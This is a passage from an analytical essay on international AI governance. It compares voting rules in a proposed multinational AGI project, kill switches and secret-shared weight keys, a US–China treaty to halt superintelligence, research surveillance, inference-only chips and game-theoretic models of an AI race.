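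Fixed weights also become outdated. The victors of 1945 gave themselves permanent seats on the UN Security Council, and India, now the most populous country, still has none. *Voting Rules in International Organizations* surveys the major systems and finds all of them unsatisfactory in some way, because rules that allow quick decisions tend to leave some members unprotected.

Interim terms are meant to limit this problem. Nobody knows how to design a good government for a world with superintelligence, and Forethought expects people to design a better one later, with AI to help them. But the draft treaty doesn't specify what happens if members miss the deadline. If the interim terms continued, Washington could keep its 52% by refusing to agree to new ones. Intelsat's members took four years to negotiate and ratify their permanent terms, which could be a very long time during an intelligence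 explosion.

### How much the votes are worth

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. Suppose three partners hold 50%, 49% and 1% of the votes, and a proposal needs more than half to pass. The largest partner can win with either of the others, but those two can't win without it. Political scientists measure voting power by counting how often a member can turn a losing coalition into a winning one, and by that measure the partner with 1% has as much power as the partner with 49%.

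The United States alone decides ordinary questions in MacAskill's project. The other members hold 48% of the votes but can't change the result, however they divide those votes among themselves. Intelsat's ordinary votes worked in much the same way at first.

Major decisions, however, require two thirds of the vote. This gives the United States a veto, because the other members together have only 48%. The nine founders together have 67%, barely above the 66.7% they need, so they would have to be unanimous if every other country opposed them. If the eight allies split their 15% equally, each would have just under 1.9%, and losing one would reduce the founders' total to about 65%.

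If China bought all of the 23% and persuaded every country with a reserved share to join it, together they would hold 33%, just too little to block the founders. A Chinese negotiator would see much the same problem that Gromyko saw in the Baruch Plan. A governing council with two members, the United States and China, would give Beijing the veto it lacks under this plan.

These figures assume that every share carries a vote, which may not be true. Companies can't vote, and Forethought doesn't say whether the project would recalculate the percentages without their shares, or whether the reserved 10% carries votes. The table shows what would happen if the project did recalculate them.

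| Buyers of the 23% | Does the reserved 10% vote? | United States | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52% | 67% |
| Countries | No | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| Companies | Yes | 67.5% | 87% |
| Companies | No | 77.6% | 100% |

If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could pass the two-thirds test alone. It would reach two-thirds once non-voting investors held 22% of the equity, so if the reserved 10% had no votes, companies would need to buy only another 12%. American technology companies could easily be among the buyers, so private American investment could remove the allies' protection without anyone amending the treaty.

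The other safeguard is a rule that two thirds of the founders must agree. A major decision would need the support of six of the nine, so the United States would need five allies, and the four chip-making countries could block a decision by voting together. But this rule appears only in MacAskill's summary and his table of proposals. The draft treaty requires two thirds of the vote share for major decisions and doesn't mention a separate count of founders. Read literally, it would let the United States amend the treaty by itself in either of the table's last two cases. The United States could also decide which countries were in good standing and therefore which ones to cut off from trade.

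This is probably a slip in a rough draft, since it would defeat the purpose of the plan, and it would be easy to correct. The treaty could include the founders' rule, or it could copy Intelsat and require the American votes plus a fixed percentage from other countries. The advantage of the second option is that the United States would still need its allies' votes, however many shares were sold to companies.

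The list of major decisions matters as much as the threshold. It covers when to "deploy" a model, but it's unclear whether that includes using a model inside the project to design its successor. Much of an intelligence explosion could happen before any customer saw the result. Two thirds of the members' votes would be needed to approve a general safety policy for AI development, which might restrict this internal use. If the policy didn't, Washington could decide how quickly to proceed through the most dangerous period.

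### Whether technical locks can bind the host

The allies' votes are useful to them only if the United States obeys the result. MacAskill worries that the United States might build AGI with their help and then take over the data centres, half of which would be on American soil. As technical safeguards, he suggests kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use and encrypted model weights that could be unlocked only if six founders agreed.

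Mathematicians have long known how to divide a key in this way. In the method MacAskill mentions, Shamir's secret sharing, the key K is part of a formula whose other numbers are random:

f(x) = K + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each founder receives the value of f for a different x. Any six values are enough to work out the whole formula, including the key K. Five reveal nothing about the key, because they are consistent with every possible one. The United States couldn't unlock the weights alone, even with unlimited computing power.

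Encrypted weights are harder to protect when the project uses the model, because a computer has to decrypt them to run them, and whoever controls the building then has a chance to copy them. Specialised chips can decrypt weights internally and hide them from the computer's operator, but they offer less protection against a government that can take the chips apart in a laboratory. Encryption therefore works best on a model that is switched off, and the project would presumably want to keep its most useful model running.

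A kill switch has a similar weakness, because soldiers who seize a data centre can disconnect it. A better design would make the chips stop unless they regularly received permission to continue, so that disconnecting them would shut them down. But if any single founder could withhold permission, New Zealand could halt the whole project, which is far more power than its votes give it. If several founders had to act together, a seizure might be over before they agreed.

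MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he mentions a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. The allies could then deny their chips to an American government that broke the treaty, but the American-owned chips would still work.

Distributing the data centres may be the strongest safeguard, as it was for the consultants who designed the atomic authority of 1946. If the United States seized its half, the allies would still have theirs, and because there are eight of them, they could assemble the six pieces of the key without American help. American negotiators might object that this would let the allies unlock the model against an American veto. The United States would still have an advantage, because American companies own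 enormous data centres outside the project, and a government willing to break the treaty could seize those too.

The draft treaty also calls for rules that stop the AI from being loyal to one country or person. An AI that refused to help a government break the treaty would be a better safeguard than a switch, because every stolen copy would also refuse. It would also make an AI-enabled coup harder. However, anyone with the weights and enough computing power can try to retrain the model to obey.

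These measures would make a seizure slower, more expensive and much easier to notice. That could deter a government that might drift into taking control, and it would give the allies some time to respond. The measures wouldn't stop a government that already had a decisive lead and had decided to break the treaty openly. Forethought lists enforcement in that situation as an unsolved problem. The allies would have more leverage before AGI, while the United States still needed Dutch chipmaking machines, so they would be wise to insist on working locks before supplying the hardware.

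### Most of humanity against one country alone

The nine founding countries have about 9% of the world's population. Nigeria has roughly two thirds as many people as the United States, but its reserved share would be about 0.2% of the equity, compared with 52% for the United States. A seat on the governing board would require more than 1% of the investment. MacAskill calls the founding group unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to give more than one country a say.

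That defence is fairly strong if the alternative is an American government project. Washington would decide ordinary matters either way, but in the joint project it would need the support of five allies to change the AI's basic rules or release a model. People in the allied countries would clearly gain. Nigerians would gain less, because they would depend on promises they couldn't enforce. They would still be somewhat safer if no single president could redirect the AI.

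The project could also hurt outsiders. Chip-making countries might otherwise have used their supplies to restrain Washington, but the project would give them a reason to side with it. It would spread power among its members while leaving everyone else with fewer possible protectors.

The defence is weaker if the alternative is several private companies under ordinary regulation. The project would then replace independent developers with a single one, and MacAskill lists the concentration and abuse of power among its disadvantages. He still tentatively favours an international project, but has become more hesitant since he first wrote the plan. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion would be fairly mild and that ordinary commercial incentives would make AI safe, either of which would reduce the need for a monopoly.

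It is also uncertain whether the United States would agree to share anything. MacAskill hopes it would want the allies' money, researchers and guaranteed chip supplies, and he lists threats the allies could make if it didn't, from closing their markets to building a rival project. He expects such threats to be more effective if governments believe an intelligence explosion is close, because they would then fear losing all power. In June 2026, Washington cut off even its closest allies from two models without consulting them, which suggests that it doesn't yet feel much need for their consent.

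### A European laboratory or a world monopoly

Europeans created Airbus to avoid depending on American technology, and it now sells more airliners than Boeing. MacAskill suggests that an "Airbus for AGI" could strengthen the allies in negotiations. European politicians more often talk about a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva. Chatham House describes CERN as a publicly funded institution with 23 member states that has concentrated on fundamental science. CERN provides machines too expensive for most countries to build alone, but doesn't stop others from doing physics.

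CFG's *Building CERN for AI* applies this idea to trustworthy AI. The founders would be European countries and partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. National representatives would set the strategy, scientists would run the research, and companies could advise but not govern. Important decisions could require a supermajority of all full members as well as a supermajority of the founders. Members could suspend or expel a country that leaked technology. CFG estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, most of it for data centres.

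Such a laboratory would add a centre of power without banning the others. It would do little by itself to stop a race, and might even add a competitor. But it would give Europeans an alternative if American companies or officials cut off their access, a protection that votes in an American-led project can't provide.

On December 2, 2026, seven countries launched the European Future AI Initiative, a much smaller version of MacAskill's project. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) lists Germany and the Netherlands among the founders, and both would also be founders of MacAskill's project. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026), European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said at the launch conference in Paris that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technology over the past year.

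A public consortium will own the laboratory, which will be a non-profit company. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* puts the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion, partly in computing time instead of cash. The seven governments are considering contributing 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips used for AI. That equals about 11,000 processors running continuously. CFG noted in early 2025 that American companies were already building clusters of more than 100,000. The laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. It may do valuable research, but it is far too small to worry American negotiators. Europeans were in a similar position in the 1960s, when they considered threatening to build a rival satellite network, realised they couldn't, and negotiated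 the best terms they could get.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed the other extreme, a worldwide monopoly in which only one institution could develop advanced AI. Every country could join and share the benefits, but only vetted scientists could work on the most sensitive research. Members would ban all other training runs above a limit, with a suggested value of 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of MacAskill's threshold. They would also withhold AI chips and chipmaking equipment from countries that refused to join or broke the rules.

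MAGIC would also work more cautiously than MacAskill's project. Its researchers would first try to make provably safe models as capable as existing ones, and would build more capable models only if they succeeded. The facility would be cut off from the internet and located in a neutral country such as Singapore. The location would avoid giving one superpower physical control, although Singapore couldn't defend the site against a superpower that tried to seize it.

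*Taking control* (2023), a companion proposal, claims that MAGIC would give the world democratic oversight of dangerous AI. That would depend on how members voted, but Hausenloy and colleagues propose no voting rule. They also don't address whether governments could agree to the ban. MAGIC would include far more of humanity than MacAskill's plan. But because every rival laboratory would be closed, its members would need even stronger protection against whoever controlled the votes, and the proposal provides none.

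## A treaty led by the United States and China to halt superintelligence

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published a draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would put the United States and China in charge of the halt. Unlike MAGIC, which would close other projects and run its own, the treaty would only stop development. The researchers argue that developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify stopping. They also accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree.

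### What the treaty would forbid

The draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval in advance, and inspectors may monitor them. Smaller runs need no approval. Further training of models that existed before the treaty has its own limit of 10²³, because by mid-2025 50 to 100 models were already above the 10²⁴ limit, many of them free to download.

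Nobody can count the operations on every computer in the world, so the draft also limits hardware. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia, must keep the chips at a declared site that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. If unmonitored, they could break the lower rule by performing 10²² operations in about a week, but would take about two years to perform the 10²⁴ needed to break the upper one. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ in less than three hours.

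The limits are far below what frontier developers use. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, the training run would have used about a thousand times the computation allowed by the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. People could keep using existing models, and companies would still own their data centres.

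Governments would have 120 days to find their larger clusters of chips and bring them into declared sites. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory. Finding big data centres looks feasible because satellites can detect their size, heat and power lines, but Scher and colleagues expect finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult. If inspectors couldn't tell what a site was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off. The draft also allows for remote switches that the treaty's governing council could use.

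Limits on chips alone would soon fail, because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computation. The computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold each year. After four years at that rate, 16 unmonitored chips could do in nine days what used to take them two years. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on training spread across many small sites. A technical body would decide which research to monitor and which to ban. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research, but research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

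Countries that broke the rules would normally face sanctions and visa bans first. As a last resort, any member could sabotage a violator's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, whether or not the violator had joined the treaty. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and it couldn't use the attack to take territory or change a government.

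### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council governs the treaty, and its first members are the United States and China. It sets policy, approves surprise inspections and appoints the director-general of the technical body. Both members must agree before the Council can act, and either can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency the director-general can change the limits without the Council, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

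China would be protected against being outvoted, as the Soviet Union was not under the Baruch Plan. Other countries would have very little protection. A Brazilian laboratory that wanted to train a model with 10²³ operations would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese one, both physically present at the site. Brazil's government would have no vote. It could suggest amendments, which the Council could ignore. It could also attend a review conference every three years and take part in other debates if the Council invited it.

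According to the commentary on amendments, major revisions require "substantial support from the parties", but under the article itself, an amendment takes effect as soon as the Council agrees. Two governments could therefore rewrite the obligations of all the others. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, an amendment binds only the members that ratify it.

The Council can expand, and Scher and colleagues expect that it might admit states with significant power or leverage over AI. But the draft sets no criteria for admission, and each new member would gain a veto, so the United States and China would have good reason to keep the Council small. Scher and colleagues partly share this preference, because a treaty is easier to adapt when few parties can modify it.

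The vetoes also make it hard to use the treaty against either founder. A surprise inspection needs the agreement of the whole Council, and nothing in the draft stops a member from voting on its own case. China could block an inspection in China, and the United States could block a finding that it had bombed someone without good reason. The main restraints on each would be the other's intelligence service, which members must not obstruct under the treaty, and the danger that the other would retaliate or leave the treaty. Any other country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's demand.

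A member may withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. It must first destroy its larger chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or send them abroad to a place the Council approves. It also remains open to attack if it later tries to build superintelligence. The Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, would presumably have to give up that industry to leave. Nobody could impose the same terms on the United States or China without risking a major war. In practice, those two states would be the most free to leave, even though their departure would do the most damage.

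There is a reasonable case for giving the United States and China special powers. They lead in AI, a treaty that either of them rejected would achieve little, and a slow assembly might not stop a dangerous project in time. North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty also shows why Scher and colleagues want to deter countries from leaving. But these reasons explain only why the two states need a veto over limits on themselves, not why they should be able to change other countries' duties without their consent.

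### Whether a halt would lead to tyranny

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", because governments would centralise AI hardware, monitor training and track researchers. But they think the present course is worse. If it continues, they expect a private company, perhaps with government help, to build superintelligence with very little public oversight, and they expect between one and ten people to control it.

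This comparison assumes that the superintelligence would obey those people, which Scher and colleagues consider unlikely with present methods. If it didn't obey, the main danger would be extinction, and who owned it would hardly matter. Their argument about tyranny should therefore appeal most to readers who are more optimistic than they are about controlling AI. They also compare the treaty only with a race, and someone could accept that the race is worse and still want a treaty with better protections.

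*AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the global governance needed to enforce a pause would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent global tyranny. The MIRI draft would give governments new ways to abuse their power, but it seems much less likely to lead to permanent tyranny. It creates no world army, and two rival governments would have to run it together. The near-permanent regimes that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe would need AGI to enforce their rules. A successful halt would keep AGI from everyone, including the enforcers, so a tyrant would still need human helpers.

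Abuse within individual countries is a more immediate worry. Scher and colleagues suggest safeguards such as multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency, but leave most of the details to each country. Their draft creates no court in which a researcher or company could challenge the technical body's decisions. It gives whistleblowers more protection. Members may not punish them, contracts that forbid them to speak become void, and other members offer them and their families asylum.

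### What it takes to police research

The treaty's limits on research would intrude most on people's lives. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Eight is half the number the treaty would let anyone own without monitoring. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small, so inspectors would have to watch researchers as well as chips.

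Scher describes 28 ways to do this. Companies that had worked on frontier AI might have to accept resident auditors, monitoring software on work devices, and an AI that read all their code. Researchers might have to submit papers for review before publication, or work in secure rooms without their phones. To find secret projects, governments could pay informers, interview researchers, run sting operations and search property. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might approve the searches. The list also includes polygraphs, although scientists have not established that they work as a screening tool.

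The treaty would probably put tens of thousands of people under close watch, a tiny fraction of the number Bostrom's Panopticon would record. But one of the 28 measures would affect every user of a monitored AI service, because software would scan their prompts and the model's answers for signs of banned research. Many AI companies already scan for prohibited uses, but under the treaty they would also have to convince foreign inspectors that they had scanned everything. The scanning would matter more as AI took over AI research, because a secret project would then need chips but no human experts.

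Scher prefers automated checks that alert a human inspector only to possible violations. These would protect privacy much better than an official reading people's messages. However, whoever controls the software could secretly widen the search, so the people it monitors would need a way to confirm what it searches for.

The effect on civil liberties would depend largely on the country. In the United States, a ban on publishing a new training method would probably face a First Amendment challenge. American law already treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on the principle. A government without independent courts could use the same monitoring against dissidents,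 and Scher warns that bad actors could use these methods for political repression. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

The treaty's proponents defend the restrictions on research partly as a way to avoid wider surveillance. If training keeps getting cheaper, ordinary home computers will eventually be able to produce dangerous models, and inspectors would then have to monitor those computers too. Waiting also makes a halt more intrusive, because once models can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors have to control how people use them as well as who trains them. This is a good argument for acting early if the danger is real, but someone who doubts the danger has no reason to accept either kind of surveillance.

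### Chips that can't train models

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from institutions in the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run finished models but can't perform some of the operations that training requires. Some of these chips might have a single approved model built into their circuits. The older chips would remain under supervision until the new ones replaced them.

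Chips that cannot train AI models would reduce the need for authority inside data centres. An inspector would not have to read anyone's code to know that these chips aren't being used for training, and no official could order them to start. A remote switch, by contrast, gives whoever controls it power over every business that relies on the chips. Tom's Hardware's 2024 article *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations*, about an earlier proposal to regulate AI hardware, pointed out that a criminal who gained control of such a switch could use it to cut off legitimate users.

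Someone would still have to police the factories and decide which models to approve. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Fithian and two Berkeley colleagues, the economist Barry Eichengreen and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, point out that ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced chip-printing machines and depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. A handful of governments could therefore control the world's supply of new chips. The three also want a thorough census of existing chips, so inspectors would have years of work before the new hardware could replace some of them.

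The pause would also benefit the companies that were ahead when it began. According to Mint, with no new models to compete against, their owners could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. If the approved model is built into the chip, a mistaken approval is hard to correct without replacing the hardware.

Inference-only chips have the lasting advantage of limiting how quickly someone could cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Ordinary chips would keep accumulating during the pause. If a country had ten times as many by the end, a secret project that would have taken ten months at the start could take one, leaving other countries nine fewer months to notice and respond.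 Inspectors would need more and more authority to provide the same protection. The MIRI draft tries to prevent this by letting the Council cap chip production. Inference-only chips would allow production to continue without adding to the stock that could train a new model.

Neither approach deals with chips that inspectors never find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *Is a pause enforceable*, treat hidden capacity as the problem that determines whether enforcement can work, and Scher also regards secret data centres as the hardest challenge. Fithian is more optimistic, because a project large enough to advance the frontier would need an enormous number of chips for months. But his argument weakens as training methods improve, so a long hardwired pause might still need some limits on research.

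### How a halt would end

Governments often accept extraordinary powers because they expect them to be temporary, but whether they are depends largely on what happens when the parties can't agree. The MIRI draft has unlimited duration. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a research field that has been solving safety problems for years and strong controls on misuse, but the treaty's articles contain none of them. Lifting the halt would require an amendment, so either the United States or China could keep it in force indefinitely by refusing. A government that had fallen behind in AI, or had come to value the surveillance, might well refuse.

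Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties on arms control and the environment, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement. None of them sets criteria for ending the treaty entirely. Most of their exit rules deal with a member that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. Such rules can be enough when members can accept the consequences of leaving, as the United States did in 2002 when it withdrew from a treaty limiting missile defences. They offer less protection under the MIRI draft, which requires a country that leaves to give up its advanced chips.

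Finke recommends a fixed term of five years for the treaty, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. Member governments would have to accept them, which prevents the organisation from imposing standards that are too strict or too lax. If members couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the treaty for two more or end it. A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose this notice period because developers have built a frontier data centre in about four months, and members might need to respond quickly if an outsider started one.

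Under Finke's plan, the restrictions end unless governments agree to continue them, whereas under the MIRI draft they continue unless both Council members agree to end them. Finke's default protects better against permanent emergency powers, but it could end a halt while AI was still just as dangerous. Companies that expected the treaty to expire could also prepare for a race to begin on the final day, as Finke acknowledges.

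The ban on the largest training runs could continue until governments agreed to lift it, while the power to monitor researchers and scan prompts could expire every few years unless they renewed it. But renewal can become a formality. American presidents renewed the national emergency over Iran, which began in 1979, every year for more than four decades. A renewal vote would be a better check if it included countries that were subject to the monitoring but didn't run it.

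### From stopping AI to owning it

A body that can only stop AI development can keep everyone from building superintelligence, but it can't use superintelligence to disarm its opponents. Unlike the American consultants of 1946, Scher and colleagues assume that inspection can work without ownership. Their technical body could ask for copies of the medium-sized models it had approved, but it would not build frontier models.

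Some parts of the draft could nevertheless let the treaty's leaders move from stopping advanced AI to owning it. The technical body may allow training above the limit for activities that the director-general considers safe, unless a Council member objects. The exemption is meant for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but if Washington and Beijing agreed, they could stretch it to cover a project of their own. The Council can also order violators to give up their chips.

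The clearest way the treaty could concentrate power is through the conditions for ending it. One suggested condition for lifting the halt is a globally monitored AI project "that proceeds with due caution". If the Council created this project, the United States and China would initially control it, and everyone else might have been out of frontier development for decades. Finke warns that a global project could become powerful compared with any single member state. If the restrictions also could not end until a particular country took part, that country would have considerable influence over how long they lasted.

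Rivalry between the two governments makes a joint monopoly less likely, since each would have to trust the other with half of it. Rivalry does less to prevent one of them from cheating. Under this draft, a government that enforced the halt abroad while running a secret project at home could gain a decisive strategic advantage, and the treaty would have helped it by shutting down its competitors.

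A better treaty could let the Council stop a dangerous training run immediately but require a vote of all members before anyone could restart frontier development or receive a large exemption. The halt would be just as strong. The United States and China would lose only the power to decide between themselves who builds superintelligence first, though they might be very reluctant to give that up.

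## Rival powers without a common authority: racing and mutual sabotage

If the United States and China never sign a treaty, the world will keep at least two centres of power for a while, and nobody will have to trust a council. The main argument against leaving AI to rivals is that each has a reason to neglect safety because the others might. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this argument into a small mathematical model. Other researchers have since looked for conditions under which rivals would prefer to hold back, and some think rivals could restrain each other just by threatening sabotage.

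### A model of the race

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

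A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, and everyone gets 0 after a disaster. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − e, where e is their enmity towards the winner. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it expects s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the payoff for losing. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

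s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e)

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The runner-up could overtake by cutting its safety to 0.2, for an expected payoff of 0.2, but it can get the same by letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5). If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can choose complete safety with the same lead, because the runner-up no longer minds losing enough to cut its own safety and overtake.

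Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the runner-up tends to be closer to the leader when more teams compete. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, enmity is 1, and all teams know each other's capabilities, the paper's formula gives an average disaster risk of 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread between 0 and 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

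Information about capabilities can also increase the danger. In the case where two teams face a 67% risk if they know both their own and each other's capabilities, the risk is 50% if they know neither. This weakens the case for using inspectors to make the race more transparent. But *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) describes later work in which revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in a highly rivalrous race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

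Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out differences in enmity, uncertain estimates of capability, and decisions that change over time. The teams in it also can't attack each other or agree to stop, and it doesn't include the effects of secrecy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two sides to cooperate on safety research.

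The model also barely accounts for power. Apart from the losers' enmity, it counts a safe AI as a success even if that AI lets one team rule everyone. Its races are safest when one team has a large lead or few teams compete, which is also when power is most likely to end up with a single winner. Reducing enmity makes the race safer without removing competitors or widening the gap between them. Keeping capabilities secret can do the same, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements.

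### When rivals would rather hold back

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, an article on the legal site Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Whether they are right depends on how much each country expects to gain from winning the race and to lose in a disaster.

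In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the danger. Countries that move at the same pace are equally likely to come first, but one that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x of less than half.

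A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2. The table uses these values to show the payoffs when c is below 2 and when it is above 2.

| Shared cost of danger | Both hold back | One accelerates alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 each | 7 for the accelerator, 3 for the other | 5 each |
| 3 | 6 each | 5 for the accelerator, 1 for the other | 3 each |

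When the cost is 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, so both end up with 5 when they could have had 6. In this prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back would be worth little. When the cost is 3, a country that expects its rival to hold back does best by holding back too, so an agreement could last. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate would still accelerate, because it would get 3 instead of 1. Martin and Kelly's conclusion therefore holds only if governments believe that the danger is large and trust each other enough to act on that belief.

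Other payoffs lead to different games. In Abraham and colleagues' model, one reckless country creates as much danger as two. If two were much worse than one, a country might prefer to stop even while its rival raced on. That would be a game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, thinks Chicken is the better comparison for AI. A government might prefer a race even to a mutual pause if it sees very little chance of disaster and values victory more than it fears defeat, according to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

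The two countries may also be unequal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe and that pausing removes it. Both governments pause if they consider a catastrophe bad enough, and both race if they worry less about it, especially when they are nearly level. In some cases in between, both would pause if they trusted each other. In others, the leader pauses because it can probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. A leader that slows down to set an example could therefore tempt its rival to speed up.

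Roussel and colleagues think a stable pause is becoming more plausible, and they cite open letters, expert statements and opinion polls as signs that people take the danger more seriously. This is fairly weak evidence about two governments, because the model depends on what their leaders believe and polls measure public fears. President Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins". A government that put the risk of catastrophe at 1% would also need to consider the catastrophe far worse before it would pause.

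It isn't clear whether a close race makes agreement harder. In the models, rivals are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level. Yet an essay in Lawfare, written after the Chinese company DeepSeek matched recent American reasoning models in early 2025, argues that a truce makes more sense in a close race because it preserves the balance of power. Both claims can be true, since the models describe what equal rivals do if they race, while a truce between them leaves neither in an inferior position. An agreement in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, would have required the Soviet Union to accept an inferior position.

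A leader could also offer to share some technology if its rival leaves the race. In a 2022 model by Stafford and Trager, summarised in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, the leader has reason to do this unless the rival is too close behind. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear energy. Such a deal would make the AI race safer, but one country would still build the most capable AI and the other would depend on what the leader chose to share.

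### Whether rivals can trust each other

Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, as saying of China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose arms control altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They observe that countries are investing so much in AI because it could greatly amplify a state's power. In RAND's terms, they expect a large difference between A and B.

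Verification would have to start within each country. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, by Sytsma and Alvin Moon, points out that a government can't prove it is complying if it doesn't know what its own AI companies are doing. Sytsma and Moon recommend licences, facility audits, accident reports and registers of computing power. Rival states that want to avoid a world authority may therefore need stronger domestic authorities, which create opportunities for abuse.

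Repeated dealings can encourage restraint. If either country accelerates, the other can respond by accelerating permanently, so a short-term gain may lead to a long race that leaves both worse off. Abraham and colleagues find that this threat is most effective when AGI seems distant and both countries profit from slower progress. If a country expects AGI next month, it has little reason to fear a punishment that would take years.

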